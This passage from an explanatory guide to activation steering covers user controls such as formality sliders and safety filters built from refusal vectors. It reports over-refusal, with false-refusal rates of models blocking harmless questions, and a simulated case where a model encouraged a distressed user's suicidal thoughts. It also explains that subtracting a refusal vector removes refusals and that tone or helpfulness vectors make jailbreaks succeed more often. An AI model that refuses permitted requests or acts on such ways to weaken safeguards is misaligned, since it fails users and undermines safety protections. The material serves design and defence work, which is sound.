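The vector is therefore less valuable than the material used to make it. If the contrast pairs are saved, recording 250 of them again takes only 500 runs. Choosing the layer, finding the end stop and having people rate the replies will take much longer. A provider may run the old and new models at the same time while it moves users over, so each vector needs a label with the exact model version, and the server should reject any vector whose label doesn't match the model.

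Personal vectors are harder to replace. If Chen's vector came from choices between pairs of replies, the provider must have kept those choices, which may be private, to rebuild the vector. If Chen uploaded the vector without examples, Chen will have to make a new one.

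## Designing what the user sees and adjusts

A builder with a tested vector and a safe range of strengths still has to decide who moves the control, when the setting can change, how many traits the user can adjust, and whether the user sees the current setting. The server would add the same vector whether Ana dragged the formality slider herself, answered a few questions before her first chat, or let the system infer her preference from her messages.

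### Slider, calibration or learning

Bo and colleagues built all three designs. They describe each one by its agency (how much the user, rather than the system, decides) and its fluidity (how readily the setting changes during a conversation). They first tested, on five open models, whether steering with their vectors moved recommendations along dimensions such as budget to luxury and kids to adults. Tests like these can show that a control works, but not whether people will choose good settings.

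Fourteen people then planned activities with three steered chatbots and an ordinary one that they could only prompt. Every participant used all four, so someone who rated everything highly would raise all four average ratings equally. Bo and colleagues compared the conversations with participants' stated preferences.

| Interface | Who sets the strength | When it changes | Correlation with stated preferences |
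|---|---|---|---|
| Slider | The user | When the user moves it | 0.46 |
| Calibration | The system, from the user's choices between answers | Before the conversation | 0.59 |
| Learning | The system, from what the user writes | During the conversation | 0.26 |
| Prompting alone | No strength to set | – | 0.11 |

Calibration did best, perhaps because choosing between two answers is easier than deciding whether one's taste in restaurants is +30 or +60. Learning did worst of the steered designs. It has little information about the user early in a conversation, and people don't always mention what they care about.

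A correlation measures whether people with stronger preferences got more strongly steered answers, but not whether they got the level they wanted. If three people wanted levels of 20, 40 and 60 and got 60, 80 and 100, the correlation would be 1, even though every answer was 40 points too high.

For one participant, P2, calibration produced a setting that didn't match their preference, and P2 corrected the recommendations by prompting. As a hypothetical example of how calibration can fail, suppose the system starts with a scale from −100 to 100 and discards half of what remains after each choice. A user whose true preference is +40 sees a cheap diner and an expensive restaurant, and picks the diner because it serves Thai food. The system discards the luxury half of the scale, so no later choice can bring the setting above zero. The user can still type "somewhere a bit nicer", because the words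 change the activations that the vector is added to. A strong enough vector would override that request, which is a reason to keep calibrated settings moderate.

Satisfaction, perceived control and likelihood of use did not differ significantly between the four interfaces, but all 14 participants gave their highest rating to one of the three steered interfaces. If favorites were random, this would happen about 2% of the time (0.75¹⁴), so the result is unlikely to be pure chance, though novelty may have contributed. Participants preferred different steered versions, depending on how much they valued control, ease of use and transparency. Averaging hides this disagreement because one person's high rating for the slider cancels another's low one.

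### What 14 people can show

Small studies are useful for finding problems such as P2's, but not for ranking designs. With 14 people, a simple comparison of two interfaces has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is about 0.8 standard deviations or more, so a moderate difference in satisfaction could easily have gone unnoticed.

The correlations are also uncertain. If each was calculated from one point per participant, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.09 to 0.85 for calibration and about −0.45 to 0.61 for prompting. These intervals overlap so much that a larger study could change the order in the table.

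Participants also adjusted one trait at a time, but real plans involve several. A family on a budget that wants a quiet, early dinner would need three or four controls, and their vectors might interfere with each other.

The prompting condition matters most for deciding whether to build a steering control. Participants got no guidance on what to write, and an ordinary chatbot can't account for a budget the user never mentions. A slider labeled "budget" and "luxury" gets the user to state that preference. Part of the gap between 0.11 and 0.46 may therefore come from asking users what they prefer. A short form could do that just as well and add "The user prefers inexpensive places" to the prompt.

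### Sliders that suggest what to change

In October 2026, *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu) tested an interface that automatically finds traits for the user to adjust. For each writing request, it generates 30 drafts with Qwen3.5-4B, averages the activations in each draft, and uses PCA to find up to three directions along which the drafts differ most. A second model names each direction based on drafts from both ends of it. A request to describe a thunderstorm produced sliders for "Vividness", "Sensory" and "Dissonance".

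Sixteen people revised five texts with these sliders and the same five by prompting. They rated each interface from 1 to 7. The table gives the median ratings and the average time.

| Measure | Prompting | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5 | 2 |
| Effort | 6 | 2 |
| Frustration | 5 | 2 |
| Perceived success | 6 | 6 |
| Time per text | 5.7 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| Changes per text | 3.5 | 4.5 |

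The sliders made revising much easier, and participants felt no less successful. But when they had to choose which interface gave them more control, nine picked the sliders and seven picked prompting. They split eight to eight on which they preferred for their own writing. One who preferred prompting wrote, "I have the freedom to explain what exactly I want."

Mallavarapu and Gu told participants to rely on the sliders in that condition, although the full interface also accepts prompts. Several participants asked for both sliders and prompts. The even split therefore reflects how participants judged sliders as a replacement for typing, which few products would attempt.

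Fifteen of the 16 said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt. One participant wanted the storm to feel more uncomfortable but couldn't find a word for it until they saw the slider named "Dissonance". This is good evidence for suggesting traits to people, but weaker evidence for activation steering, because a button that adds "make it more dissonant" to the prompt would suggest the same thing. In a follow-up, eight other people compared the names of these sliders with names proposed by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. They preferred DimSteer's set in 21 of 32 comparisons, but judged individual names from the two sources useful about equally often (81% and 84%). They saw only the names, so the follow-up didn't test how well either set would work as controls.

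The sliders also had side effects. Participants' median agreement that a slider changed only what its label described was 4.5 out of 7, barely above neutral. Side effects were likely at the strengths used, because at either end of a slider the system added a vector 1.5 times as long as the activation. Since PCA directions are at right angles to each other, three sliders at their ends would add a combined vector about 2.6 times as long as the activation. Mallavarapu and Gu leave blind ratings of the finished texts to future work, so the sliders could have lowered the quality of the texts while saving time, without the writers noticing.

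After a user moved a slider, a new draft took an average of 14.9 seconds to appear. The interface sent a request only after the slider stopped, and it stored earlier drafts so that users could return to them immediately. A faster server would shorten the delay, but users would still have to wait for the model to write, unlike when they adjust the brightness of a photo.

### Sliders without activation steering

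Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, presented at the interface conference UIST in November, let users select a phrase in their own prompt, such as "funny", and turn it into a slider. The slider sets how strongly the phrase affects the word probabilities. It uses the same mixing rule as *DIAL* and no steering vector, so the study helps distinguish the slider from the method behind it.

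Twelve people tried to reproduce target texts that each had four required properties. They matched an average of 3.61 properties with the widgets and 3.31 by prompting. They rated their sense of control at 6.25 out of 7 with the widgets and 4.08 with prompting. One participant said of prompting for a shorter text, "I wanted 50%, but it compressed to 20%."

The widgets came with suggested preferences, highlights of the words each one had affected, and a map of earlier versions, any of which could have contributed to the higher ratings. Even so, the study shows that people can get the benefits of a slider without activation steering. The study probably also helps explain the split over control in DimSteer, since Zhang and colleagues' participants could edit the prompt when the widgets didn't cover what they wanted.

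Zhang and colleagues also compared their sliders with the simplest alternative, a number written into the prompt, such as "formality: 2/7". They varied the setting from 1 to 7 and had a language model rate the results on the same scale. Each step raised the rating by an average of 0.61 with the sliders and 0.32 with the written number, while a perfect control would raise it by 1. The model's ratings agreed only moderately with those of human raters. Still, a company that puts a prompt behind its slider should write and test a separate instruction for each position instead of inserting a number.

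Participants could also choose other kinds of widget, and their choices suggest which traits suit a slider. They used sliders most often for tone, on-off switches mostly for including or leaving out content, and menus mostly for the audience. Sliders made up about half of the widgets but 86% of the adjustments, so people kept changing them after they had settled the rest. For simple, well-defined tasks, eight of the 12 participants preferred to just type.

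### Preferences after a month

All these studies asked people what they thought after a single session. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a much longer and larger study, with 3,534 adults in the UK. The researchers trained a vector for relationship-seeking behavior, which includes humor, simulated emotion and claims of personal experience, and applied it to Llama 3.1 70B at five strengths from −1 to 1. They assigned the strengths at random, so participants did not adjust the steering themselves.

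An earlier calibration study with 297 people confirmed that the behavior rose steadily across the five strengths, with no significant trend in the coherence of the replies. In the main experiment, 2,028 people talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The other 1,506 had one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

People liked moderately relationship-seeking versions best. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people tired of the relationship-seeking versions and grew to like the cold ones more. They found the two equally helpful throughout.

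Users of the relationship-seeking versions showed more attachment. They felt sadder when conversations ended, and this difference widened over the month. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, one more person came to want the AI more while liking it less. Four weeks of use did not measurably improve emotional or social health.

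An ordinary warmth slider would probably have weaker effects, since it needn't make the model claim feelings or experiences. People who choose their own setting may also react differently from people who are assigned one. But the results suggest that a setting chosen on the first day poorly predicts what the same person will want a month later. This is a particular problem for the learning design. If the system raises the strength whenever a user responds well, it will move towards the level of warmth that appeals most at first. A company that judges the control by how often people return could mistake attachment for satisfaction.

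### Showing what the system has inferred

A system that learns from conversation makes inferences about the user, and its builder has to decide whether to show them. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed users the inferences made by Llama 2 13B Chat. They trained linear probes to read the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the model's activations. A panel beside the chat displayed the model's current inference for each, with a confidence level. Users could pin an inference to 100% or 0%, and the system then steered the model accordingly and rewrote its answer.

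The system used separate probes to read user traits and to steer the model's answers. The steering probes were slightly less accurate at recognizing a user's gender, but they changed answers in the intended way for 93% of test questions, compared with 80% for the reading probes. A product that both displays and adjusts a trait may need a separate vector for each task.

Nineteen people asked for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They used a plain chatbot, a chatbot with the panel, and a chatbot with both the panel and its controls. After six messages, the guesses about their age, gender and education were correct 78% of the time on average. Over whole conversations, the guesses were correct 70% of the time for men and 59% for women.

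By moving the controls, participants uncovered behavior they couldn't have seen in an ordinary chat. When one asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives and set the status to low, the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days. A woman found that she got better answers when she told the system she was male, which she said made her sad. Nearly half of the participants found a biased response.

Reactions to the panel were mostly favorable, though five participants found it uncomfortable to see the chatbot's guesses about them and seven worried about privacy. Participants rated their desire to see the guesses at 6.1 out of 7 and their desire for the controls at 6.0. One explained that if the model forms a picture of the user anyway, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it". Sixteen of the 19 participants were students or researchers, so people less interested in how chatbots work may want these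 features less.

The argument for showing users what the system has guessed about them is stronger when the system acts on the guess. If Ana's chatbot infers that she likes formal replies and steers accordingly, she can correct it only if she knows about the guess. If the setting were hidden, she would be in the same position as users of Fable 5's first safeguard.

### When a display raises trust but not understanding

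A number on the screen can also make users overconfident. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write a system prompt for a chatbot that gives emotional support. About half saw a chart of the chatbot's predicted personality, which the system computed by measuring the prompt's activations along vectors for traits such as empathy, formality and sycophancy.

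People needed help predicting their chatbots' traits. Their predictions differed significantly from the measured values for 11 of the 15 traits that the team could analyze. They expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, honest and funny than the measurements indicated, and less sycophantic and serious. The measurements are only estimates of behavior, and the estimate for hallucination was poor.

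People who saw the chart revised their prompts about as often as those who didn't (1.64 prompts on average, compared with 1.58), ended up with similar chatbots, and felt no better able to predict unwanted behavior. But they trusted their chatbot more (5.6 out of 7, compared with 5.1) and rated the chart 6.0 for helpfulness. The task may have been too easy for the chart to matter, and participants had only ten minutes to chat. Still, a company can't assume that people understand a model better because they like a display.

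A slider labeled "Formality: 70" shows Ana the setting she chose but not its effect on the text. It will read 70 even on a request where the vector makes the text less formal. An example of the text at that setting is more informative, and people in DimSteer looked for such evidence. Thirteen of the 16 used a view that marked the differences between the original draft and the steered one, and nine kept it open throughout.

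### How many traits to offer

A catalog of SAE features could give users thousands of controls, but few would know where to start. *Designing Intuitive Interfaces for Feature Steering of LLMs* (2025) describes an interface for laypeople built on Ember, Goodfire's discontinued steering service, using Llama 3.1 8B. Two rounds of user research guided the design. Existing tools overwhelmed people with too many features to steer, and user testing found that laypeople benefited most from creating a persona for a specific purpose. The team therefore simplified the controls and placed responses side by side so users could see the effect of steering.

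A persona such as "patient tutor" can combine several features under one name, so the user doesn't have to adjust each one and the builder can test the combination in advance. The finding is about what people wanted from feature steering, though, and they might have been just as happy with a persona written as a prompt.

DimSteer limits its panel to three suggested sliders and lets users name a trait of their own, which five of the 16 participants did. That seems a reasonable pattern for a product, but a vector made on the spot hasn't been tested for accuracy or reliability. For a custom trait, it is safer to send the user's words to the model as an instruction.

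### Putting the formality slider on the screen

For Ana's app, these studies support a single visible slider next to a normal chat box. It starts at zero, and both ends are within the functional range. One of Zhang and colleagues' participants had to "test the maximum first" to learn what a slider's range meant. A short sample reply at each end would spare Ana that step and help her choose a position.

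The app could offer an optional calibration step for people who would rather choose between pairs of replies than pick a position on the slider. The replies in each pair should differ only in formality, as in contrast pairs, so that people choose based on tone rather than content. The app should then show Ana the resulting slider position with a sample reply and let her change it. She could then notice a bad setting and drag the slider back, instead of working around it by prompting, as P2 had to.

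When Ana moves the slider, the app can rewrite the last reply and show both versions with the differences marked. She can keep the original if the formal version has dropped a fact or become longer than she wanted. Marking the differences is most useful for catching side effects she wasn't looking for.

A reset button should return the strength to zero, rewrite the last reply without steering, and offer a new chat in case earlier formal replies still affect the tone. If a user types "just give me the casual version", the app could ask whether they want this once or from now on, and move the slider only if they answer "from now on".

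If the company later adds learning, the app can suggest a new position and wait for Ana to accept it. It could also ask her after a few weeks whether the setting still suits her, since Kirk and colleagues found that first impressions of a chatbot's manner don't last.

Before building these controls on activation steering, the company can test whether written instructions would work as well. It would give people the same slider, samples and reset button in two versions. The slider would apply a steering vector in one version and tested written instructions in the other. If people do equally well with both, the written instructions are the better choice because they are easier to maintain.

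## Using steering as a safety filter

A company could use the same equation to make a chatbot more cautious instead of more formal. Suppose it builds a homework helper for children on an open model meant for adults. The company could compute a refusal vector from requests that the model declines and requests that it answers, then add this vector to the model's activations for every reply.

### Why a constant push blocks harmless requests

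Imagine that the model declines a request when its activation scores above 3 along the refusal direction, and that the company adds 2 to every score:

| Request | Score before | Score after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do volcanoes erupt? | 0 | 2 | Answered |
| How did people die at Pompeii? | 1.8 | 3.8 | Refused |
| In my story, how does a boy build a firework? | 1.5 | 3.5 | Refused |
| How do I make a bomb? | 4 | 6 | Refused, as before |

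The push stops the disguised request for a firework, but it also stops a history question. Changing the strength wouldn't help, because the history question starts closer to the limit. Any push strong enough to stop the firework request would stop the history question too.

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this trade-off in Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft. They asked it how to make a Molotov cocktail, collected 52 SAE features that were active when it refused, and tested which raised refusals most. They then fixed the strongest one's activation at 10 or 12 on every request and compared this with a system prompt about safety.

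| Setting | Harmful-compliance rate | False refusals | General knowledge (MMLU) | Math word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 41.7% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 30.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature at 10 | 9.4% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature at 12 | 4.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

At a steering strength of 12, the model answered very few harmful requests, but it refused two-thirds of the harmless ones and got most of the math wrong. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the knowledge and math tests, so the model was making more mistakes, and on multiple-choice questions it picked option C far too often. Steering with a feature for Western philosophy could reduce accuracy even more, so the loss seems to come from strong feature steering in general rather than from caution.

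The system prompt preserved accuracy but increased false refusals. On XSTest, which includes harmless requests with alarming words, it raised them from 22% to 55%, while steering with the feature at 12 raised them to 46%.

### Steering only when a test is met

The volcano question needs no push at all. Conditional activation steering (CAST), introduced by Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, therefore uses one vector to detect harmful requests and another to cause the refusal. It has four steps:

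1. Compute a refusal vector v. Lee and colleagues combined 100 harmless instructions with 100 pairs of openings, such as "Sorry I can't" and "Sure! Let me", and used PCA to find the direction that separates refusing from complying.

2. Compute a condition vector c in the same way, this time from the requests themselves. They used 4,050 harmful requests from 45 categories and an equal number of harmless ones.

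3. While the model reads a new request, compare its activation h at one layer with c.

4. If the result passes a threshold θ, add αv at every token of the reply. Otherwise, leave the model alone.

The comparison in step 3 measures how closely h lines up with c. Leaving out a small adjustment that Lee and colleagues make in practice, it is

s = |h · c| / (‖h‖ ‖c‖)

For example, suppose c is (0, 0, 1) and the threshold is 0.5. For the activation (1.0, 0.5, −0.2), s is 0.2 / 1.14, or 0.18, so the system leaves the activation unchanged. For (0.6, 0.4, 1.2), s is 1.2 / 1.4, or 0.86, so the system adds the refusal vector. If αv is (0, 2, 0), the activation becomes (0.6, 2.4, 1.2).

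The builder searches over training examples to choose the layer, the threshold and which side of the threshold counts as harmful. In Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model, harmful requests scored lower, so the system steered when s fell below 0.048 at layer 7. The thresholds that work range from 0 to 0.1 in Hermes 2 Pro but from 0.4 to 0.6 in Zephyr Beta, so the builder has to repeat the search for every model.

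Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 harmful and 500 harmless requests. These are three of them:

| Model | Measure | Unsteered | Constant push | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro | Harmful-compliance rate | 80.7% | 2.0% | 16.7% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | False refusals | 1.0% | 91.8% | 2.4% |
| Zephyr Beta | Harmful-compliance rate | 64.2% | 0.7% | 11.8% |
| Zephyr Beta | False refusals | 0.2% | 94.8% | 6.8% |
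| Qwen 1.5 32B | Harmful-compliance rate | 19.3% | 15.6% | 13.3% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | False refusals | 3.0% | 80.6% | 3.2% |

CAST kept most of the protection and removed nearly all of the false refusals. But the harmless requests in the test were easy to recognize, because they came from the same collection as the harmless training examples and asked for things like the names of two countries that use the euro. The test is therefore weak evidence of how CAST would handle harmless questions that sound dangerous.

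A builder can also reverse the test, so that the model refuses everything except one subject. A homework helper could use this to decline whatever isn't schoolwork. Lee and colleagues found that the reversed test works better for subjects that differ sharply from the rest. It was more effective for hate speech than for legal opinions. Schoolwork would probably be harder than either because it covers so many subjects.

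### A push that shrinks on harmless requests

With CAST, a harmless request that fails the test gets the full push. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replace the on-off test with a table of numbers, M, that computes a different push for each activation:

h' = h + αMh

They choose M so that the push, Mh, is close to zero for harmless requests and close to the refusal vector for harmful ones. The first requirement relies on the null space, an idea from linear algebra. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers and every harmless example lies on the horizontal axis, at points such as (1, 0), (3, 0) and (−2, 0). The vertical direction is their null space because none of them extends up or down. A push that depends only on an activation's height must therefore be zero for all of them.

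Let the push be the activation's height multiplied by (1, 1):

| Request | Activation | Push | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, like the examples | (3, 0) | (0, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Harmless, slightly unusual | (2, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.3) | (2.3, 0.6) |
| Harmful | (1, 2) | (2, 2) | (3, 4) |
| Harmless, unlike any example | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (4, 4) |

The last row shows the method's weakness. If the company's harmless examples contain no questions about war, a history question may lie well off the line and get the same push as a harmful request. With thousands of real activations, the harmless examples may also not be exactly zero in any direction. Sheng and colleagues therefore use the directions in which they are smallest, so the push on harmless requests is small but not zero.

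They tested the method on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The harmful requests used seven kinds of jailbreak, which is a way of wording or disguising a request to get past a model's refusals. The harmless ones came from XSTest. Averaged over the three models, the results are:

| Method | Harmful-compliance rate | False refusals | Math word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 68.9% | 9.5% | 85.3% |
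| Constant push | 0.2% | 72.8% | 22.0% |
| CAST | 26.4% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AlphaSteer | 4.2% | 11.3% | 86.0% |

CAST scored zero on math in all three models. Sheng and colleagues think its detector misclassified math problems as malicious requests, which would make a homework helper useless. The failure may be specific to their settings, since CAST caused little loss of general knowledge in a later comparison by another team. But it shows why a builder should test the detector on every kind of request the product will get. Sheng and colleagues didn't test larger models or models trained to reason at length.

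### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

That later comparison, *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026), is a harder test of all these methods. It starts from 50 harmful requests that each model had answered. For each request, it adds 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings, and ten harmless requests. Five of the harmless requests keep the original's structure, and five reuse its alarming words.

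They also tested AdaSteer, which adjusts the strength of the refusal vector for each request and adds a second vector to counteract it on harmless requests. The table shows averages across four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

| Method | Harmful-compliance rate | False refusals | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 69.6% | 1.6% | 63.8% |
| Constant push | 9.8% | 48.5% | 47.3% |
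| CAST | 27.5% | 19.7% | 62.5% |
| AdaSteer | 14.7% | 16.9% | 57.8% |
| AlphaSteer | 20.2% | 10.3% | 56.8% |

CAST preserved general knowledge best, but refused almost one in five of the harmless requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered the model's MMLU score by only 0.07 points but raised false refusals from 3% to 29%. A builder who checked only general ability would have missed this increase. AlphaSteer had the fewest false refusals on average, but it still refused 26% of the harmless requests on the same Llama model. Most of these had the structure of a harmful request without its dangerous words.

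The ranking also changed with the model. On Llama-4-Scout, with 109 billion parameters, AlphaSteer stopped more harmful requests than any other method but had the highest false-refusal rate, 25%. The constant push had a false-refusal rate of only 5.5% but let the model answer 37.5% of harmful requests. These false-refusal rates are higher than a product would see in ordinary traffic, because Canesse and colleagues wrote the harmless requests to resemble harmful ones. A children's product will still get many such requests, since children ask about wars, poisons, bodies and death.

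### Keeping activations within a normal range

Some harmful replies begin with a change in the model's character. In *The Assistant Axis*, a paper partly from Anthropic, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. They subtracted each model's average activation in these roles from its average activation as the normal assistant. The result, which they call the assistant axis, measures how far a model has moved from its usual character.

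Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum τ for the score along this axis:

h' = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v has length 1. If v is (0, 1, 0) and τ is 0.8, the activation (1.0, 0.5, −0.2) scores 0.5, which is 0.3 below τ, so capping changes it to (1.0, 0.8, −0.2). An activation that scores 1.3 stays the same. Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of their recorded scores, close to the normal assistant's average, and applied the cap at 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen3-32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

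Capping reduced harmful responses to role-playing jailbreaks by nearly 60%, without lowering overall results on tests of instruction following, knowledge, math and emotional intelligence. None of those tests measures false refusals. Before capping, these jailbreaks succeeded at least 65% of the time, so about a quarter would still work after a 60% reduction.

Capping can also reduce harm that builds up over many turns, and this use matters more for children. Models stayed close to their usual character when helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts, and capping reduced this. A filter that checks only the wording of a request could miss this gradual harm.

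However, a persona can be far from the assistant without being dangerous. Lu and colleagues found that the "angel" and "demon" personas were about equally far from it, though the demon gave more harmful answers. A cap on this distance could therefore also make harmless characters blander, such as a pirate in a child's bedtime story.

The minimum also depends on language. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) computed the axis for Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. With a minimum calibrated in English, capping would change the model's normal state in all 30 other languages, with the largest changes in those with the least text online. They didn't measure whether this makes answers worse, but a company that sells its homework helper in Kenya should calibrate and test the cap in Swahili.

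### What a 1% error rate means at scale

Suppose the homework helper gets a million requests, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are harmful. A filter that blocks 95% of the harmful requests blocks 950. If it also wrongly blocks 1% of the 999,000 harmless requests, it blocks another 9,990. Fewer than one in eleven blocked requests is harmful, although both error rates sound low.

| False-refusal rate | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocked requests that are harmful |
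|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90% |

The filter's benefit is even smaller because the model already refuses many harmful requests by itself. If it refuses 900 of the 1,000 harmful requests, a filter that catches 95% of the rest stops only 95 more. The filter then blocks about 105 harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stops. The harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse are also probably harder to catch than average.

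At CAST's 2.4% false refusal rate on Hermes 2 Pro, a filter would block about 24,000 of every million harmless requests. Small test sets can't show whether a filter is good enough at this scale. Even with no false refusals in 500 harmless requests, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless requests with no false refusals.

A slower, more accurate classifier can help as a second check, because it only has to run on 10,940 of the million requests. If it confirms 95% of the harmful ones and clears 90% of the harmless ones, the product blocks about 900 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones. This assumes the two checks make different mistakes. If both react to the word "poison", the second will clear fewer harmless requests.

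### Steering compared with a separate classifier

A classifier that reads the request can block it or send it to another model. O'Brien and colleagues instead used a classifier to decide when to steer. Phi-3 Mini then answered 14% of harmful requests, compared with 4% when it was steered constantly, because the classifier missed some of them. But the model lost much less of its usefulness on harmless requests.

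Even after a classifier correctly flags a harmful request, steering can fail to make the model refuse it. When Lee and colleagues steered Danube 3 toward refusal on every request, it still answered 23% of the harmful ones. Using a perfect classifier to decide when to steer would have left the same 23% answered, whereas blocking every flagged request would have left none.

Steering has two advantages over a block. CAST's detector uses activations that the model has to compute anyway, so the provider doesn't need to run a second model. A steered model can also give a different answer instead of refusing. When Lu and colleagues steered towards the assistant end of their axis, the models mostly redirected the conversation to something harmless. For example, when Llama was playing an eco-extremist and was asked how to disrupt harmful businesses, the steered model suggested boycotts and reports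 to regulators. Such an answer may serve a child who asks an awkward question better than a refusal would.

The provider can also use the detector without steering. If the activations pass the threshold, the provider blocks the request or sends it to a more cautious model, and tells the user. Claude Fable 5's visible fallback rerouted flagged requests in this way. It covered cybersecurity, biology and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), according to the launch post quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*.

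Visible filters make mistakes too. Montti (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* that the version relaunched around July 1 had a new classifier that may cause false positives. Users can see these mistakes, unlike those of Fable 5's original hidden safeguard. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that companies should treat promises about changes made while a model runs as seriously as the published rules for its behavior.

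For a clearly dangerous request, a visible block is better than steering because it is more reliable and users can report its errors. Steering is more useful for borderline requests, where the classifier is unsure and a careful answer is better than none. O'Brien and colleagues suggest dividing requests in a similar way.

### What users should be able to loosen

A single caution slider would apply the same caution to a question about the Second World War as to a request for a weapon. CAST allows a separate condition vector and threshold for each category, and Lee and colleagues combined several conditions in one model. The homework helper could have a condition each for violence, sexual content and medical questions. A parent could then loosen the violence filter for a teenager studying history without changing the others.

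Loosening the filter should raise the threshold for detecting harm and leave the steering strength unchanged. Weaker steering makes refusals less reliable across the whole category, including for its worst requests. A higher threshold releases the doubtful cases first and still blocks the clearest ones. The loosest setting should turn the filter off, never make the strength negative, because a parent who wants fewer interruptions isn't asking to remove the model's existing refusals. Lee and colleagues removed such refusals in chosen categories by subtracting the refusal vector.

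The provider should not let anyone else change the filters for severe harm, such as help with weapons or the sexual exploitation of children. The developer can choose the starting thresholds for the other filters, and parents can adjust them within limits. In a product for adults, users could adjust the thresholds themselves, for example to allow violence in a crime novel.

A child shouldn't be able to loosen the filter, but should be told when it blocks a question and be able to ask a parent or teacher to review the question. Some topics need an exception to this review process. For example, a filter for sexual content could block a child who is trying to describe abuse, and passing the question to a parent could put the child in danger. The company should test such messages separately and respond to them by telling the child how to reach trained help.

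## Checking what a harmless control does to safeguards

A steering control can weaken a model's refusals even if its builder only wanted to change tone, format or helpfulness. The builder of the formality slider is unlikely to notice, because the acceptance test uses emails, recipes and coding questions, which the model has no reason to refuse. To find the problem, the builder has to test the model with harmful requests, and a company working on tone may see no need to collect any.

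### More valid JSON and more harmful answers

*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) tested two controls that a developer might want to ship. One makes the model write more of its output in JSON, a format that other programs can read. Its vector is the average difference in the model's activations between requests with and without an instruction to use JSON. The other makes the model more willing to help. Its vector comes from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with a refusing and a complying opening. Neither vector was meant to change how the model responds to harmful requests.

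The team added each vector to three open models and sent them 400 harmful requests, worded plainly. Two of the results show the gain beside the cost:

| Model and control | Intended gain | Harmful-compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, JSON | Valid JSON rose from 61% to 74% | Rose from 0% to 11.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, helpfulness | False refusals fell from 2% to 0% | Rose from 2% to 38.5% |

With the JSON control, the model produced 13 more valid outputs per 100 requests, but it also answered 46 of the 400 harmful requests, up from none before steering. Developers have safer ways to get those 13 outputs, such as using a program to check whether each output is valid JSON and retry if it isn't.

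The helpfulness control was more likely to cause trouble because it pushes the model away from refusing. Even so, it was a bad trade on Llama 3 8B, which had almost no false refusals to remove. (Another table in the paper puts the rise at 4% to 36%.) Gemma 7B had more false refusals to remove, and the control cut them from 18% to 1%.

Both controls also made jailbreaks more effective. On Llama 2 7B, one automated jailbreak got answers to 77% of the harmful requests without steering, 89% with the JSON control and 95% with the helpfulness control.

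All three models are small and date from 2023 or 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to current commercial models, which are much larger and often have separate classifiers that screen requests. The rates do show that a vector built from harmless examples can still weaken a model's safeguards.

### The first few words of an answer

Xiong and colleagues suggest that steering weakens refusal by changing how an answer begins. On their account, safety training mostly teaches a model to open with a refusal, and the rest of the answer follows from that opening.

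Suppose a model can begin its reply to a harmful request with either "Sorry", which has a score of 4, or the brace that starts a JSON object, which has a score of 0. Softmax gives "Sorry" a probability of 98%. If the JSON vector adds 3 to the brace's score, the probability of "Sorry" falls to 73%. The model can still refuse inside the JSON object, but its training data contained few refusals in that form, so it may fill in the fields instead. On a harmless request, the same vector changes only the format.

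To test this, the team compared the word probabilities of the steered and unsteered models throughout a set of answers. With both controls, the difference was largest in the first few tokens, especially for harmful requests, and then leveled off. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a JSON control should change the first token of any answer. A more direct test would let the unsteered model write the opening and then switch steering on. If refusals came back, the steered opening would be the cause of the earlier drop in refusals.

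### Overlap with refusal

The other proposed cause is that the vector itself points partly away from refusal. In the earlier example of a refusal filter, the model declined a request when its activation scored above 3 along the refusal direction. Suppose the casual end of the formality slider has a cosine similarity of −0.2 with that direction. At strength 4, with a vector of length 1, it lowers every score by 0.8:

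| Request | Score before | Score after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
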